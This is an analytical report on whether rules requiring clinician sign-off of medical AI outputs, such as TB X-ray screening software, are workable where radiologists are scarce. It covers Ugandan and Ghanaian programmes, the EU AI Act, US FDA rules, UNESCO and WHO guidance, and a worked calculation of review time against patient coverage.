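# Human-oversight mandates for medical AI where specialist clinicians are scarce

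## The shortage of specialists and the case against mandatory review

An oversight mandate is a legal or professional rule that a person must supervise a medical AI system. Some mandates only require a person to stay in charge of the system overall, while the strictest require a clinician to approve every output before it affects a patient. Health ministries and charities often send medical AI to rural and poor districts because those districts have few or no clinicians who can do the same work. A strict mandate therefore requires the very clinicians these districts lack. This conflict is most severe in low- and middle-income countries, but rural areas of rich countries face it too.

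Agaba (2024), in *How portable, AI X-ray machines are helping Uganda beat TB*, followed Moses Eyaru, a radiographer (a health worker who takes X-ray images) at Bududa Hospital, in a hilly district of eastern Uganda. Eyaru carried a 35 kg X-ray kit on his back up a road too rough for his motorcycle, to a village with many cases of tuberculosis (TB). He X-rayed people in the community hall, and software called CAD4TB read each image on the spot and reported whether TB was likely. People with a suspicious image then had a GeneXpert test, a molecular test for TB, and those who tested positive went on to treatment.

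Agaba says such a team usually includes clinicians, radiographers, TB nurses and laboratory technicians. The list doesn't include a radiologist, a doctor who specializes in interpreting medical images. The article at one point calls Eyaru a radiologist, but he isn't one, and the distinction matters here. A team can screen more than 150 people in a day. If a rule required a radiologist to approve each reading first, the team would have to bring one along, send the images away and wait, or cancel the screening.

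The laboratory test limits the harm from a false alarm, but it does not help a person with TB whose X-ray the software classifies as normal. Aldo Burua, who coordinates X-ray services in Uganda, told Agaba that the test can also miss the disease, and that a health worker may then start treatment based on symptoms and a suggestive AI reading.

Programmes like this are growing quickly. Agaba counted 22 digital X-ray systems bought since 2020. In the later report *Uganda's tuberculosis response goes digital, but not yet decisive*, Akankwatsa counted 79 portable units and 16 mobile clinics, which screened more than 190,000 people between 2021 and 2025. Kenya is distributing 80 AI-equipped units across 43 counties. According to KDRTV's *Kenya Showcases AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Tool for Detecting TB at UNGA81*, part of the appeal is that health workers need not wait for a specialist to review every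 image.

### How few specialists there are

Shortage figures need some care because they count different things and old ones are still cited. RAD-AID, a charity that supports radiology in poorer countries, says on its country page *Tanzania* that the country has fewer than 200 registered radiologists for 60 million people, "or roughly one radiologist per 500,000". These figures don't quite match, since one per 500,000 would mean 120 radiologists. *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs* (Marey, Ambrozaite and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure of 60. The same number appears in The Citizen's *Tanzania faces acute shortage of radiology, imaging experts*, a newspaper report that appears to be years older, so the figure is probably out of date. Even the highest of these counts means at least 300,000 Tanzanians per radiologist.

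Ghana has 0.31 radiologists per 100,000 people, against an average of 12 per 100,000 in the European Union. *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana* (Ofori-Manteaw, Ofori and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures and also cites a national audit of facilities that take X-rays. In that audit, 53.8% of facilities had no radiologist on site and 19.7% had one full time. Over half said that none of their X-rays ever received a radiologist's report.

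South Africa appears better off nationally, but its public hospitals very likely have fewer radiologists for the people they serve than the national ratio suggests. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for South African healthcare* (Pillay, 2025) cites 650 registered radiologists for 59 million people in 2022, or roughly 11 per million, compared with a European average of 127. That count includes the well-resourced private sector, but only about 17% of South Africans have medical insurance, and everyone else depends on the under-resourced public hospitals.

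Neighbouring Botswana has far fewer radiologists in its public sector than in its private one. *An audit of licenced radiological equipment and personnel in Botswana* (Nlashwa, Sinvula and colleagues, 2024) used the official registers for 2021 and found 15 radiologists for 2.36 million people, of whom only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) worked in the public sector. If 17% of the population has private cover, as the audit assumes, each public radiologist serves between 490,000 and 650,000 people. Botswana has 33 plain X-ray units per million people, well above the 20 that the World Health Organization (WHO) considers sufficient. The country can therefore produce images in every district but has almost nobody in its public service to read them, a gap that image-reading software is meant to fill.

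Where radiologists are scarce, other staff read the images. In Ghana, these are medical officers, who are doctors without specialist training, newly qualified house officers, and, informally, radiographers, whom the country does not authorize to issue diagnostic reports. Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues interviewed only eight frontline doctors about this work, one of whom said, "Once you don't know, you resort to guesswork". *Optimizing Chest X-ray Referral Using Clinical Metadata* (Obungoloch, Tumusiime and colleagues, 2026) used routine chest X-ray reports for 422 adults in southwestern Uganda. Radiographers and other imaging staff wrote those reports, and no radiologist checked them. Elsewhere, the person who sees the patient is often a mid-level health worker, a trained clinician who is not a doctor, such as a Kenyan clinical officer or a Nigerian community health extension worker.

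A Ghanaian house officer may act on a guess about an X-ray without a radiologist's signature. A rule that requires the signature only when software has read the image would hold the software to a standard that the existing service does not meet. A radiologist's reading is therefore the wrong baseline for judging the software in most of these clinics, though that alone doesn't show that the software is good enough.

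### What the software does, and how well

The same program can be assistive or autonomous, depending on the workflow. Assistive AI advises a health worker who makes the decision. In allAfrica's *Innovations to improve healthcare access and end tuberculosis*, a radiologist at Torit State Hospital in South Sudan describes this use, saying that when AI highlights possible infection, any doctor can see a problem where there is no radiologist. Autonomous AI produces an output that people act on without a clinician first reviewing it. In Bududa, CAD4TB is autonomous when its reading alone determines who gets a laboratory test, and assistive when a clinician weighs its reading against a patient's symptoms before starting treatment. A regulator who looks only at the software therefore can't tell which kind of use it is.

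A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* reports that when the WHO recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays for TB in 2021, it set targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Suppose a team screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have TB. Software that just meets both targets flags 18 of the 20, along with 294 of the 980 people without TB, so the team has 312 people to test. A human who reviewed only those 312 images could remove false alarms but would never see the two missed patients. To find them, someone would have to look at the other 688 images as well.

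### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents usually describe human oversight in terms of a loop. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines distinguish three arrangements. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human on the loop intervenes during the system's design and then monitors how it runs. A human in command controls the system's activity as a whole and decides whether, when and how to use it.

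The terms are imprecise. Marey and colleagues, for example, use "human in the loop" for continuous oversight by a health professional who works alongside the tool and may or may not approve each result. It is clearer to ask what the human does and when. Four forms cover most of the oversight found in rules and proposals, and each would look different in Eyaru's village hall.

| Form of oversight | What the human does | What it would mean in the village |
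|---|---|---|
| Prior sign-off | A clinician approves each output before it affects the patient | A radiologist confirms every reading before the team acts on it |
| Override power | A named, trained person can reject or stop the output but need not approve each one | A clinician on the team sends a coughing man for testing although the software cleared him |
| Retrospective review | A clinician checks all decisions, or a sample, after they have taken effect | A radiologist in the capital rereads some of last month's images |
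| Institutional control | A regulator, ministry or hospital decides whether and how the AI runs, and can withdraw it | The health ministry approves the software and fixes the score that counts as suspicious |

Read strictly, "in the loop" means prior sign-off, which takes the most specialist time because every patient adds to the work. A clinician can approve the AI's work through remote review, usually after the patient has been seen but before anyone gives advice.

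Each of these forms of oversight can fail in practice even when it is written down. *A mixed-method evaluation of the impact of introducing 52 digital X-ray systems* (Bakker, Krugu and colleagues, 2026) assessed an earlier programme in Ghana that installed the systems with CAD4TB. The plan included viewing stations where radiologists in regional hospitals would read images from smaller ones. The evaluators found no evidence that this remote reading ever operated. The radiologists would have had to do the extra work unpaid, the connections were poor, and the TB programme did not pay for internet data. Institutional control was also patchy. Of the health workers interviewed, 40% were unsure which CAD4TB score marks an X-ray as abnormal, and the answers ranged from 40 to 95. A worker who doesn't know the threshold can hardly judge when to override the result. Staff of Delft Imaging, the company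 that supplied the machines, helped write the evaluation, which if anything makes its unflattering findings easier to believe.

### Kabata and Thaldar's argument

In 2024 Kabata and Thaldar, two legal scholars at the University of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa, argued that requiring a human in the loop is impractical where medical experts are lacking. They start from two broad purposes that the literature gives for the requirement, safety and the protection of human values, and divide these into four tasks. The human corrects errors and biases, for instance when a poor-quality pathology slide causes the software to make a mistake. The human brings in the patient's values, which matters when a designer's preferences have shaped how a system ranks treatments. The human also explains the result to the patient and is someone the patient and the law can hold responsible.

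Kabata and Thaldar infer from these tasks who the overseer must be. European law requires someone with training and competence but doesn't specify a profession. To narrow this down, they draw on Maadi and colleagues, who hold that the overseer's expertise should match the difficulty of the task, so that ordinary human abilities are enough for identifying everyday objects but professional tasks require a professional. Kabata and Thaldar conclude that the overseer should be a medical expert, because medicine is professional and complicated.

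Kabata and Thaldar add that an expert overseer also needs to understand the system, have the information and authority to reject its output, and have time to think. Boredom and lapses of attention can produce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Expertise does not always protect against uncritical acceptance. They cite a study by Bashkirova and Krpan in which mental health practitioners with more expertise were more inclined to accept AI recommendations that matched their existing beliefs.

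In low-resource settings, AI fills gaps left by a shortage of experts. Kabata and Thaldar cite Ubenwa, an application used in rural Nigeria to detect oxygen deprivation at birth, and malaria-detection software used in parts of India that are short of microscopists and pathologists. If oversight requires an expert, nobody can comply in places that use AI because they have no expert, and enforcing the requirement would keep the AI out. Kabata and Thaldar object that the right to health covers access to care as well as its quality, so a state may not sacrifice one for the other. They propose moving the duty of oversight from the point of care to the state.

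Kabata and Thaldar write in the body of the article that full implementation "may be impractical", but they drop the hedge in the abstract. Their study is a narrative review, a selective and openly subjective reading of open-access articles published in English from 2019 to 2024. The shortage itself hardly needs more proof, given the figures from Ghana and Botswana. But they infer from the shortage that mandatory review is unworkable, and they did not visit clinics or time reviewers to test this.

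*Deus Sine Machina*, an editorial on AI in endoscopy (Iwasaki, Kawanishi and Bazerbachi, 2026), offers a serious argument in the other direction. It distinguishes AI that refines an existing service from AI that supplies a missing one. A well-staffed hospital has supervisors and second readers to catch the software's mistakes. The editorial concludes that AI should meet a stricter standard where it supplies the whole service, because a confident error there "has nowhere to be caught". This doesn't refute Kabata and Thaldar, who also want safe systems, but it shows that calling review impractical is different from calling it unnecessary, and that the places least able to provide review may be the ones where its absence does most harm.

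The argument against mandatory review also assumes that only a specialist can oversee the AI, which a literature review cannot settle. Kabata and Thaldar borrow the principle that expertise should match the task, but for a narrow task this principle could equally support oversight by a non-specialist. A clinical officer with some training may well be able to decide whether a chest X-ray warrants a sputum test, but could not choose a cancer treatment. Effective oversight depends on whether the available health workers notice when the AI is wrong, which can be tested task by task.

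The case against mandatory review also assumes that oversight means checking every output. Under that requirement, radiologists' workload grows with each person scanned, and a country with four public radiologists would almost immediately have too few. Under retrospective review, the same four could check a sample of images from every district, though too late to help patients whose images the software had already misread.

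## What the rules require

The main rules for medical AI in the European Union and the United States don't require a specialist to check every output, although the case against mandatory review assumes that the law does. The European rules require a competent person with the power to overrule the software. The American rules exempt some software from device regulation if a health professional can judge the basis of its advice, and otherwise leave most of the judging to a regulator. A recommendation from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, comes closer to requiring a human decision for every patient, but it isn't binding. Where binding law does require prior sign-off, the requirement tends to come from older rules about who may practise medicine or prescribe drugs, though it can also come from the manufacturer's instructions.

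### Which medical systems the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. MDCG (2025), non-binding guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its Artificial Intelligence Board, explains when medical software is high-risk. The software must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and EU device law must require an independent assessor, called a notified body, to examine it. Devices in risk classes IIa, IIb and III need this assessment, but most class I devices don't. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls in class IIa or above, so a program like CAD4TB would normally be high-risk in Europe.

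An exemption in device law lets a hospital make devices for its own use without involving a notified body. A teaching hospital that wrote its own X-ray software could therefore avoid the high-risk duties that a company selling an identical program would face, even though the risk to patients is the same.

For the systems it covers, the Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, and the deployer, usually the hospital or health service that uses it. Article 14 sets out what the provider must build, and Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do when using the system, including whom it assigns to oversee the system.

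### Article 14: a power to overrule

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who have this job must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
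- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools exist for the purpose;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

This lets the overseer override a result but doesn't require them to approve it first. In the earlier example of 1,000 people screened, an overseer equipped as Article 14 requires could overturn any of the software's 688 negative results. But the article doesn't require anyone to look at the images, and an overseer who hasn't looked at them has little reason to overturn a result unless the patient is visibly ill.

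Article 14 explicitly requires prior sign-off for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The legislators imposed no equivalent rule for diagnosis, which is strong evidence that the general duty of oversight doesn't include approval of every output.

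A regulator could still require something like prior sign-off under Article 14, because oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An autonomous system that diagnosed cancer might need a clinician to confirm each result, while one that sorted people for a cheap follow-up test might not. Article 14 doesn't specify how a shortage of specialists should count, and the words "context of use" allow two readings. A regulator could treat the shortage as a reason to accept lighter oversight, since the alternative is no service. The endoscopy editorial's argument supports the opposite conclusion, because a clinic without specialists has nobody to catch a confident mistake.

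Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, suggest applying proportionality through guidelines that tie oversight to the harm a patient could suffer. They accept that human oversight of every AI output is "not always practical or necessary", but they favour keeping a human in the loop for diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. Districts without specialists most often want the software for those tasks, so this proposal would do little for them. It would mainly reduce oversight of administrative and low-risk uses, which are already the easiest to supervise.

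More human intervention isn't always safer, either. The MDCG answers treat human oversight as one way of controlling risk, alongside safe design, alarms and safety information. One example is a highly autonomous surgical system whose software shouldn't let a person intervene at critical points of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. The answers also refer to supervision by health professionals "and institutions", which leaves some room for the institutional control described earlier.

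### Article 26: a competent person, who need not be a specialist

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article doesn't mention doctors, let alone radiologists or ophthalmologists, so a radiographer or nurse could do the job if the hospital could show that they were competent for the task.

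Article 26 requires overseers to have authority and support as well as competence and training. A nurse who spots a wrong result but has to defer to the software under local protocol lacks the required authority. The health workers in Ghana who didn't know which CAD4TB score counted as abnormal would probably not meet the competence requirement, whatever their professional title. A radiologist with no time to look at the cases might lack the necessary support, although the article sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per overseer.

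A deployer can still have a duty of specialist sign-off, either through the provider's instructions or under national law. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so if those require a radiologist to confirm each reading, a hospital that skips the radiologist breaks Article 26, even though neither article contains that requirement itself. A provider can therefore create a mandate that the legislators didn't write, or avoid creating one by winning approval for use without a reader. Article 26 also leaves the deployer's other legal obligations intact, so if a member state allows only doctors to report on X-rays, the hospital still needs a doctor.

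The deployer must also monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health or safety even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The logs can help a hospital review past cases by showing which results the software gave and when, but Article 26 doesn't require anyone to reread a sample of those cases.

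Article 14 requires the provider to ensure that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, doesn't mention the problem, although it arises among the deployer's staff. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes this division of responsibility as asymmetric. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the hospital can decide how many results a tired clinician has to review in an afternoon.

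### When the European duties begin

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reasons the legislators gave were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will assess compliance.

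Many high-risk systems may remain exempt after the start date, because the Act applies to those already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If public hospitals count as public authorities, most of Europe's rural hospitals would have to comply by then, while a private clinic using the same old software might never have to.

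The Commission could also narrow Article 14 before it takes effect. The amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), tells the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit for products whose own legislation already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* points out that the EU's medical device regulation does not require human oversight. That should make it hard to argue that device law already gives protection equal to Article 14's, though manufacturers could point to its rules on risk control and on preventing user error.

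In December 2025, the Commission had proposed a much larger change, which would have taken most medical AI out of the Act. According to Hogan Lovells, the Parliament and the Council left that proposal out of the deal they reached in May 2026. The firm advises manufacturers to keep designing for human oversight.

### The American test for decision-support software

American federal law imposes no general duty to oversee medical AI, but whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a human can check its reasoning. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. Unlike the statute, the guidance isn't binding.

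Software has to pass four tests to qualify for the exclusion:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, records, clinical guidelines and individual test results.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
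4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

Most of the software that programmes send to places without specialists fails the image test, which is enough to make it a device. A program that analyses chest X-rays or photographs of the retina is a device, however carefully a doctor reviews its output. The FDA also gives the example of a program that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough. The exclusion is more useful for software that works from a patient's history. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that suggests a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if the software meets the remaining tests and only one option is clinically appropriate. If the same program also analyses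 spectroscopy data to identify an infection, the agency regulates it as a device.

Independent review requires information about the software as well as the chance to approve its recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they built it on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unusual information about the patient. In one of the agency's examples, a developer trained a program on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics to recommend follow-up after a mammogram. The program still doesn't allow independent review, because the professional can't tell which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which factors drove the recommendation.

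Software for urgent decisions also fails, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A program that alerts staff to possible sepsis is therefore a device. So is one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, although a program that estimates longer-term cardiovascular risk from much the same information may not be. The agency adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. It distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt them.

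Software that fails one of the tests is still legal, but it counts as a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective before it goes on sale. The regulator thus examines the product itself when nobody can properly evaluate its advice, and otherwise leaves the checking to the professional. For a clinic with no specialist, this is more workable than a rule requiring prior sign-off, provided that the regulator's evidence comes from similar clinics.

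The FDA accepts as a reviewer anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, including registered nurses, licensed practical nurses, pharmacists, physician assistants and technologists. A nurse practitioner who runs a rural clinic alone would qualify. Patients and family caregivers don't qualify, so software that gives them medical recommendations directly is a device, though the agency may choose not to enforce its rules against low-risk products.

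The exclusion is a weaker oversight mandate than it first appears because it depends on what the developer intends the software to do and doesn't require anyone to review the software's recommendations. A developer can supply everything a nurse would need to question a recommendation, and the software will qualify even if the nurse never reads that information. The FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

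### Autonomous devices and prescribing in the United States

Software that falls outside the exclusion can still reach patients without a clinician approving each result. In January 2018 the company IDx asked the FDA to authorise IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It used the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with no approved predecessor. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) records that the agency created a new category, the retinal diagnostic software device. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists the category as Class II, a middle level of risk, with special controls. Later products could enter this category by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing one. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists AEYE Health and Eyenuk alongside Digital Diagnostics, which now makes IDx-DR.

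The safeguard here is a narrow authorisation. *IDx-DR v2.3*, a summary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes the version of the software that the FDA cleared in 2022. Health care providers may use it to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, but only with one camera model and only in adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Within those limits, the provider doesn't need an eye specialist to confirm the reading. The category covers only prescription devices, so a licensed practitioner still has to order the test or use the device. That practitioner decides whether a patient should have the test, which is a much smaller task than rereading the photographs.

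Authorising a device doesn't permit it to prescribe medicines. States decide who may prescribe, and they limit this to licensed people, mainly doctors and, within limits that vary by state, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. An AI system can draft a prescription, but one of these people has to issue it. The law therefore requires prior sign-off, and did so long before medical AI existed. A company that wants its software to renew prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off needs an exception, such as the waivers Utah has granted.

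### UNESCO and the WHO

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which member states adopted in 2021, includes the principle that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI". It recommends that humans make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment, but it doesn't specify which humans, so either a specialist or a clinical officer could make them.

How much human review this wording requires depends on what counts as a final decision. In Bududa, a health worker makes the final decision on X-rays the software flags, but a person whose X-ray it clears may go home. Nobody has formally diagnosed that person as healthy, but if they have tuberculosis that the software missed, its result was in practice the final decision. A strict reading of UNESCO's wording would require a human to look at the cleared images too, which make up most of the work.

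The WHO published guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health in the same year. One of its principles is protecting human autonomy, which means people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. Others cover safety, responsibility and inclusiveness. The WHO can't have meant that a person must read every image, because its tuberculosis recommendation lets software replace the human reader. Control must therefore include a health service's decision to use the software and set the conditions for its use.

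Neither document is binding, so a clinic breaks no law by ignoring them. But a government can copy the wording into its own law, and a ministry or donor can make compliance a condition of funding.

### African countries without an AI law

Where a country has no law on AI, its ordinary health law still applies. The EU's AI Act doesn't replace the missing law. A European manufacturer might export software with the same stop button and instructions to every market, but a clinic in Uganda that used it only on its own patients would have no duty under Article 26 to appoint an overseer.

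Professional licensing rules are likely to matter most, and they can mandate human oversight without mentioning AI. Ghana, for example, doesn't authorise radiographers to issue diagnostic reports, and that restriction still applies when software supplies the interpretation. If a radiographer hands a patient a printed AI result, it is unclear whether the radiographer has issued a report, passed on a test result, or done something the rules don't cover. A strict reading would require a doctor in facilities that have none.

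Where a country has and enforces medical device law, that law determines whether a company may sell the software and for what use. General data protection law can also apply. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing, with exceptions that include consent. A refusal of treatment would presumably qualify as such a decision. A decision not to send someone for a sputum test less clearly qualifies, even though the consequences could be just as serious.

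In public programmes, the health ministry or disease programme often has more influence than any of these laws, because it chooses the software, sets the threshold score and writes the protocol that staff follow. A ministry could easily change that protocol to add or remove a requirement that a radiologist approve each reading.

| Rule | Form of oversight | Who may oversee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
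| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Override power; no approval of each output for medical AI | People whom the deployer assigns; no set profession | Binding, but applies to medical devices only from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Assignment of an overseer, monitoring, and suspension if the system presents a risk | Anyone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Binding, from the same date |
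| US exclusion for decision-support software | A professional must be able to review the basis of the advice, but need not do so | Any licensed, registered or certified health professional | Binding statute; the FDA's guidance on it is not binding |
| US category for retinal diagnostic software | Institutional control, through FDA authorisation for a narrow use | The FDA; a health care provider uses the device without needing an eye specialist | Binding |
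| US state prescribing laws | Prior sign-off | Licensed prescribers | Binding within each state |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | A human makes final decisions on diagnosis and treatment | Any human; no set profession | Not binding |
| WHO guidance on AI for health, 2021 | Human control of health systems and medical decisions | No set profession | Not binding |
| Ordinary health law in African countries without an AI law | Varies; licensing rules can amount to prior sign-off | Whoever national law licenses for the task | Binding, but not written for AI |

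## How much specialist time review uses

A health service can comply with a prior sign-off rule only if its specialists have time to check everything the software produces. The time required is simple to calculate:

hours needed = cases × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ 60

In an illustrative example, a district takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year to look for a single disease. Its radiologist needs 3 minutes per image and has 300 hours a year for the work. Reviewing every image would take 40,000 × 3 ÷ 60 = 2,000 hours. In 300 hours the radiologist can read 6,000 images, which covers 15% of patients. If the software flags 15% of the images and the radiologist reads only those, the work takes exactly the 300 hours available.

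The missing 1,700 hours are roughly the workload of one full-time radiologist. A large hospital in a rich country could probably hire one. Botswana's public service has three or four radiologists in total, so it would have to assign at least a quarter of them to a single district.

### Cases found and false alarms

Suppose 1% of the district's patients, or 400 people, have the disease, and the software has 90% sensitivity. Suppose also that the radiologist recognises 95% of the cases among the images they read and clears 90% of the people without the disease.

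| Arrangement | Radiologist hours | Patients who get a result | Cases found, out of 400 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 40,000 | 360 | 5,640 |
| Radiologist reviews every image until the hours run out | 300 | 6,000 | 57 | 594 |
| Radiologist reviews only the images that the AI flags | 300 | 40,000 | 342 | 564 |

Full review is more accurate for the 6,000 patients it reaches, but only 60 of them have the disease. The other 340 people who have it never get a result.

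AI alone finds six times as many cases and raises about 16 false alarms for each one. Real cases and false alarms together mean 6,000 people a year need a confirmatory test, or 24 every working day, which may be more than a district laboratory can handle. At an assumed $10 per test, the false alarms cost $56,400 a year, and the programme spends $167 on testing for each case it finds. If confirmation took a $200 scan, the false alarms would cost over $1.1 million a year. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review, identifies the number of confirmatory tests as a key cost driver. That number depends on the score at which a programme sets the software to flag an image.

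Reviewing only the flagged images avoids about 5,100 of those tests, or 17 for each hour of the radiologist's time, but the radiologist wrongly dismisses 18 real cases. Nobody looks at the 34,000 images that the software clears, so this arrangement isn't full prior sign-off.

Review takes exactly 300 hours only because of the numbers chosen for the example. Software with 70% specificity, the WHO's minimum for tuberculosis, would flag 12,240 images, which would take 612 hours to review. A Ghanaian study of 1,010 patients, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted chest radiographs in tuberculosis screening*, measured 86% sensitivity and 93% specificity. With those figures, the district would find 344 cases and review would take only 156 hours. Review time also depends on how common abnormalities are. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to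 20% of chest X-rays, and the example is at the low end. At 20%, the district's software would flag about 11,800 images, nearly twice as many as the radiologist could read.

### How long a reading really takes

Measured reading times vary more than tenfold. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital over 18,680 chest X-rays and found an average of about 14 seconds per X-ray. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* found similar times in health screening, where radiologists became slower after AI was introduced. In Singapore, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) recorded a median of 2 minutes without AI and 32 seconds with it.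 The slowest times come from *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), which timed radiologists in an American hospital system as they documented X-rays of all kinds, mostly of the chest.

| Study | Seconds per image without AI | Seconds per image with AI | Hours for 40,000 images with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues (mean) | 14.8 | 13.3 | about 150 |
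| *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (median) | 14 | 19 | about 210 |
| Sridharan and colleagues (median) | 120 | 32 | about 360 |
| Huang and colleagues (mean) | 189 | 160 | about 1,780 |

The assumed 3 minutes is therefore at the slow end. The district's 300 hours allow 27 seconds per image, so at the speeds in the first two rows the radiologist could sign off every X-ray and there would be no shortage.

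Those speeds are a poor basis for planning. Shin and colleagues excluded 2,472 readings as outliers, using a cut-off of 51 seconds. Even if each had lasted only 51 seconds, including them would have raised the average to about 18 seconds. In Singapore, the radiologists had already read the same images at least four weeks before they read them with AI. Medians are also the wrong figure for planning, because a few slow cases take up much of the time. In German breast screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found a median of 16 seconds for mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, but a mean of 39 seconds.

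AI saves time mostly on images it classifies as normal. In Singapore, the median reading time for those images fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds, while critical cases still took nearly 2 minutes. In South Korea, AI saved no time on images in which it detected an abnormality. A radiologist who reads only flagged images will therefore work more slowly than these averages suggest. A radiologist who signs off every image will spend the least time on those the AI cleared, which include all the cases it missed. A 12-second review may satisfy a sign-off rule, but the rule protects patients only if the radiologist would notice an error in that time.

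### The break-even rule

Whether prior sign-off is worth its cost in coverage depends on three quantities. Let s be the share of patients whom the service can reach with review, R the average benefit to a patient of reviewed AI, and U the average benefit of unreviewed AI. Suppose patients who aren't served get nothing. Averaged over everyone, sign-off then produces a benefit of s × R, and unreviewed AI produces U. Sign-off is better only when:

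s × R > U

In the district, sign-off reaches only 15% of patients (s = 0.15), so reviewed AI would have to benefit each patient more than 6.7 times as much as unreviewed AI to do more good overall. If benefit means cases found, reviewed AI provides only 1.06 times as much (95% sensitivity against 90%), and sign-off would have to reach 95% of patients to find as many cases as unreviewed AI. Even at the Singapore speed of 32 seconds per image, the radiologist would reach only 84%.

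Evidence on report quality also suggests a small difference. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of unreviewed AI reports on chest X-rays and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The radiologists' acceptance rate was 1.04 times the AI's, far below 6.7, though acceptance rates don't measure benefit to patients.

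The result reverses if unreviewed AI does more harm than good. U is then negative, while s × R is positive as long as reviewed AI helps the patients it reaches, so requiring sign-off is better however few patients it covers. Switching the software off would also be better than using it unreviewed. Most of the protection comes from keeping the software away from patients, and review adds a benefit for the few who get it.

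False alarms alone can make U negative. With 360 cases found and 5,640 false alarms, the AI does net harm if each false alarm does more than about one-sixteenth as much harm as finding a case does good. An unnecessary sputum test does far less harm than that, but unnecessary surgery might well do more. Sign-off becomes better than unreviewed AI at a slightly lower threshold, about one-seventeenth. With coverage this low, sign-off is better only when the unreviewed software is harmful or nearly worthless.

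### Other care, waiting and less trained readers

Patients who don't get the AI may still get some care, such as a house officer's reading of the X-ray. If that care has an average benefit of C, sign-off is better when:

s × R + (1 − s) × C > U

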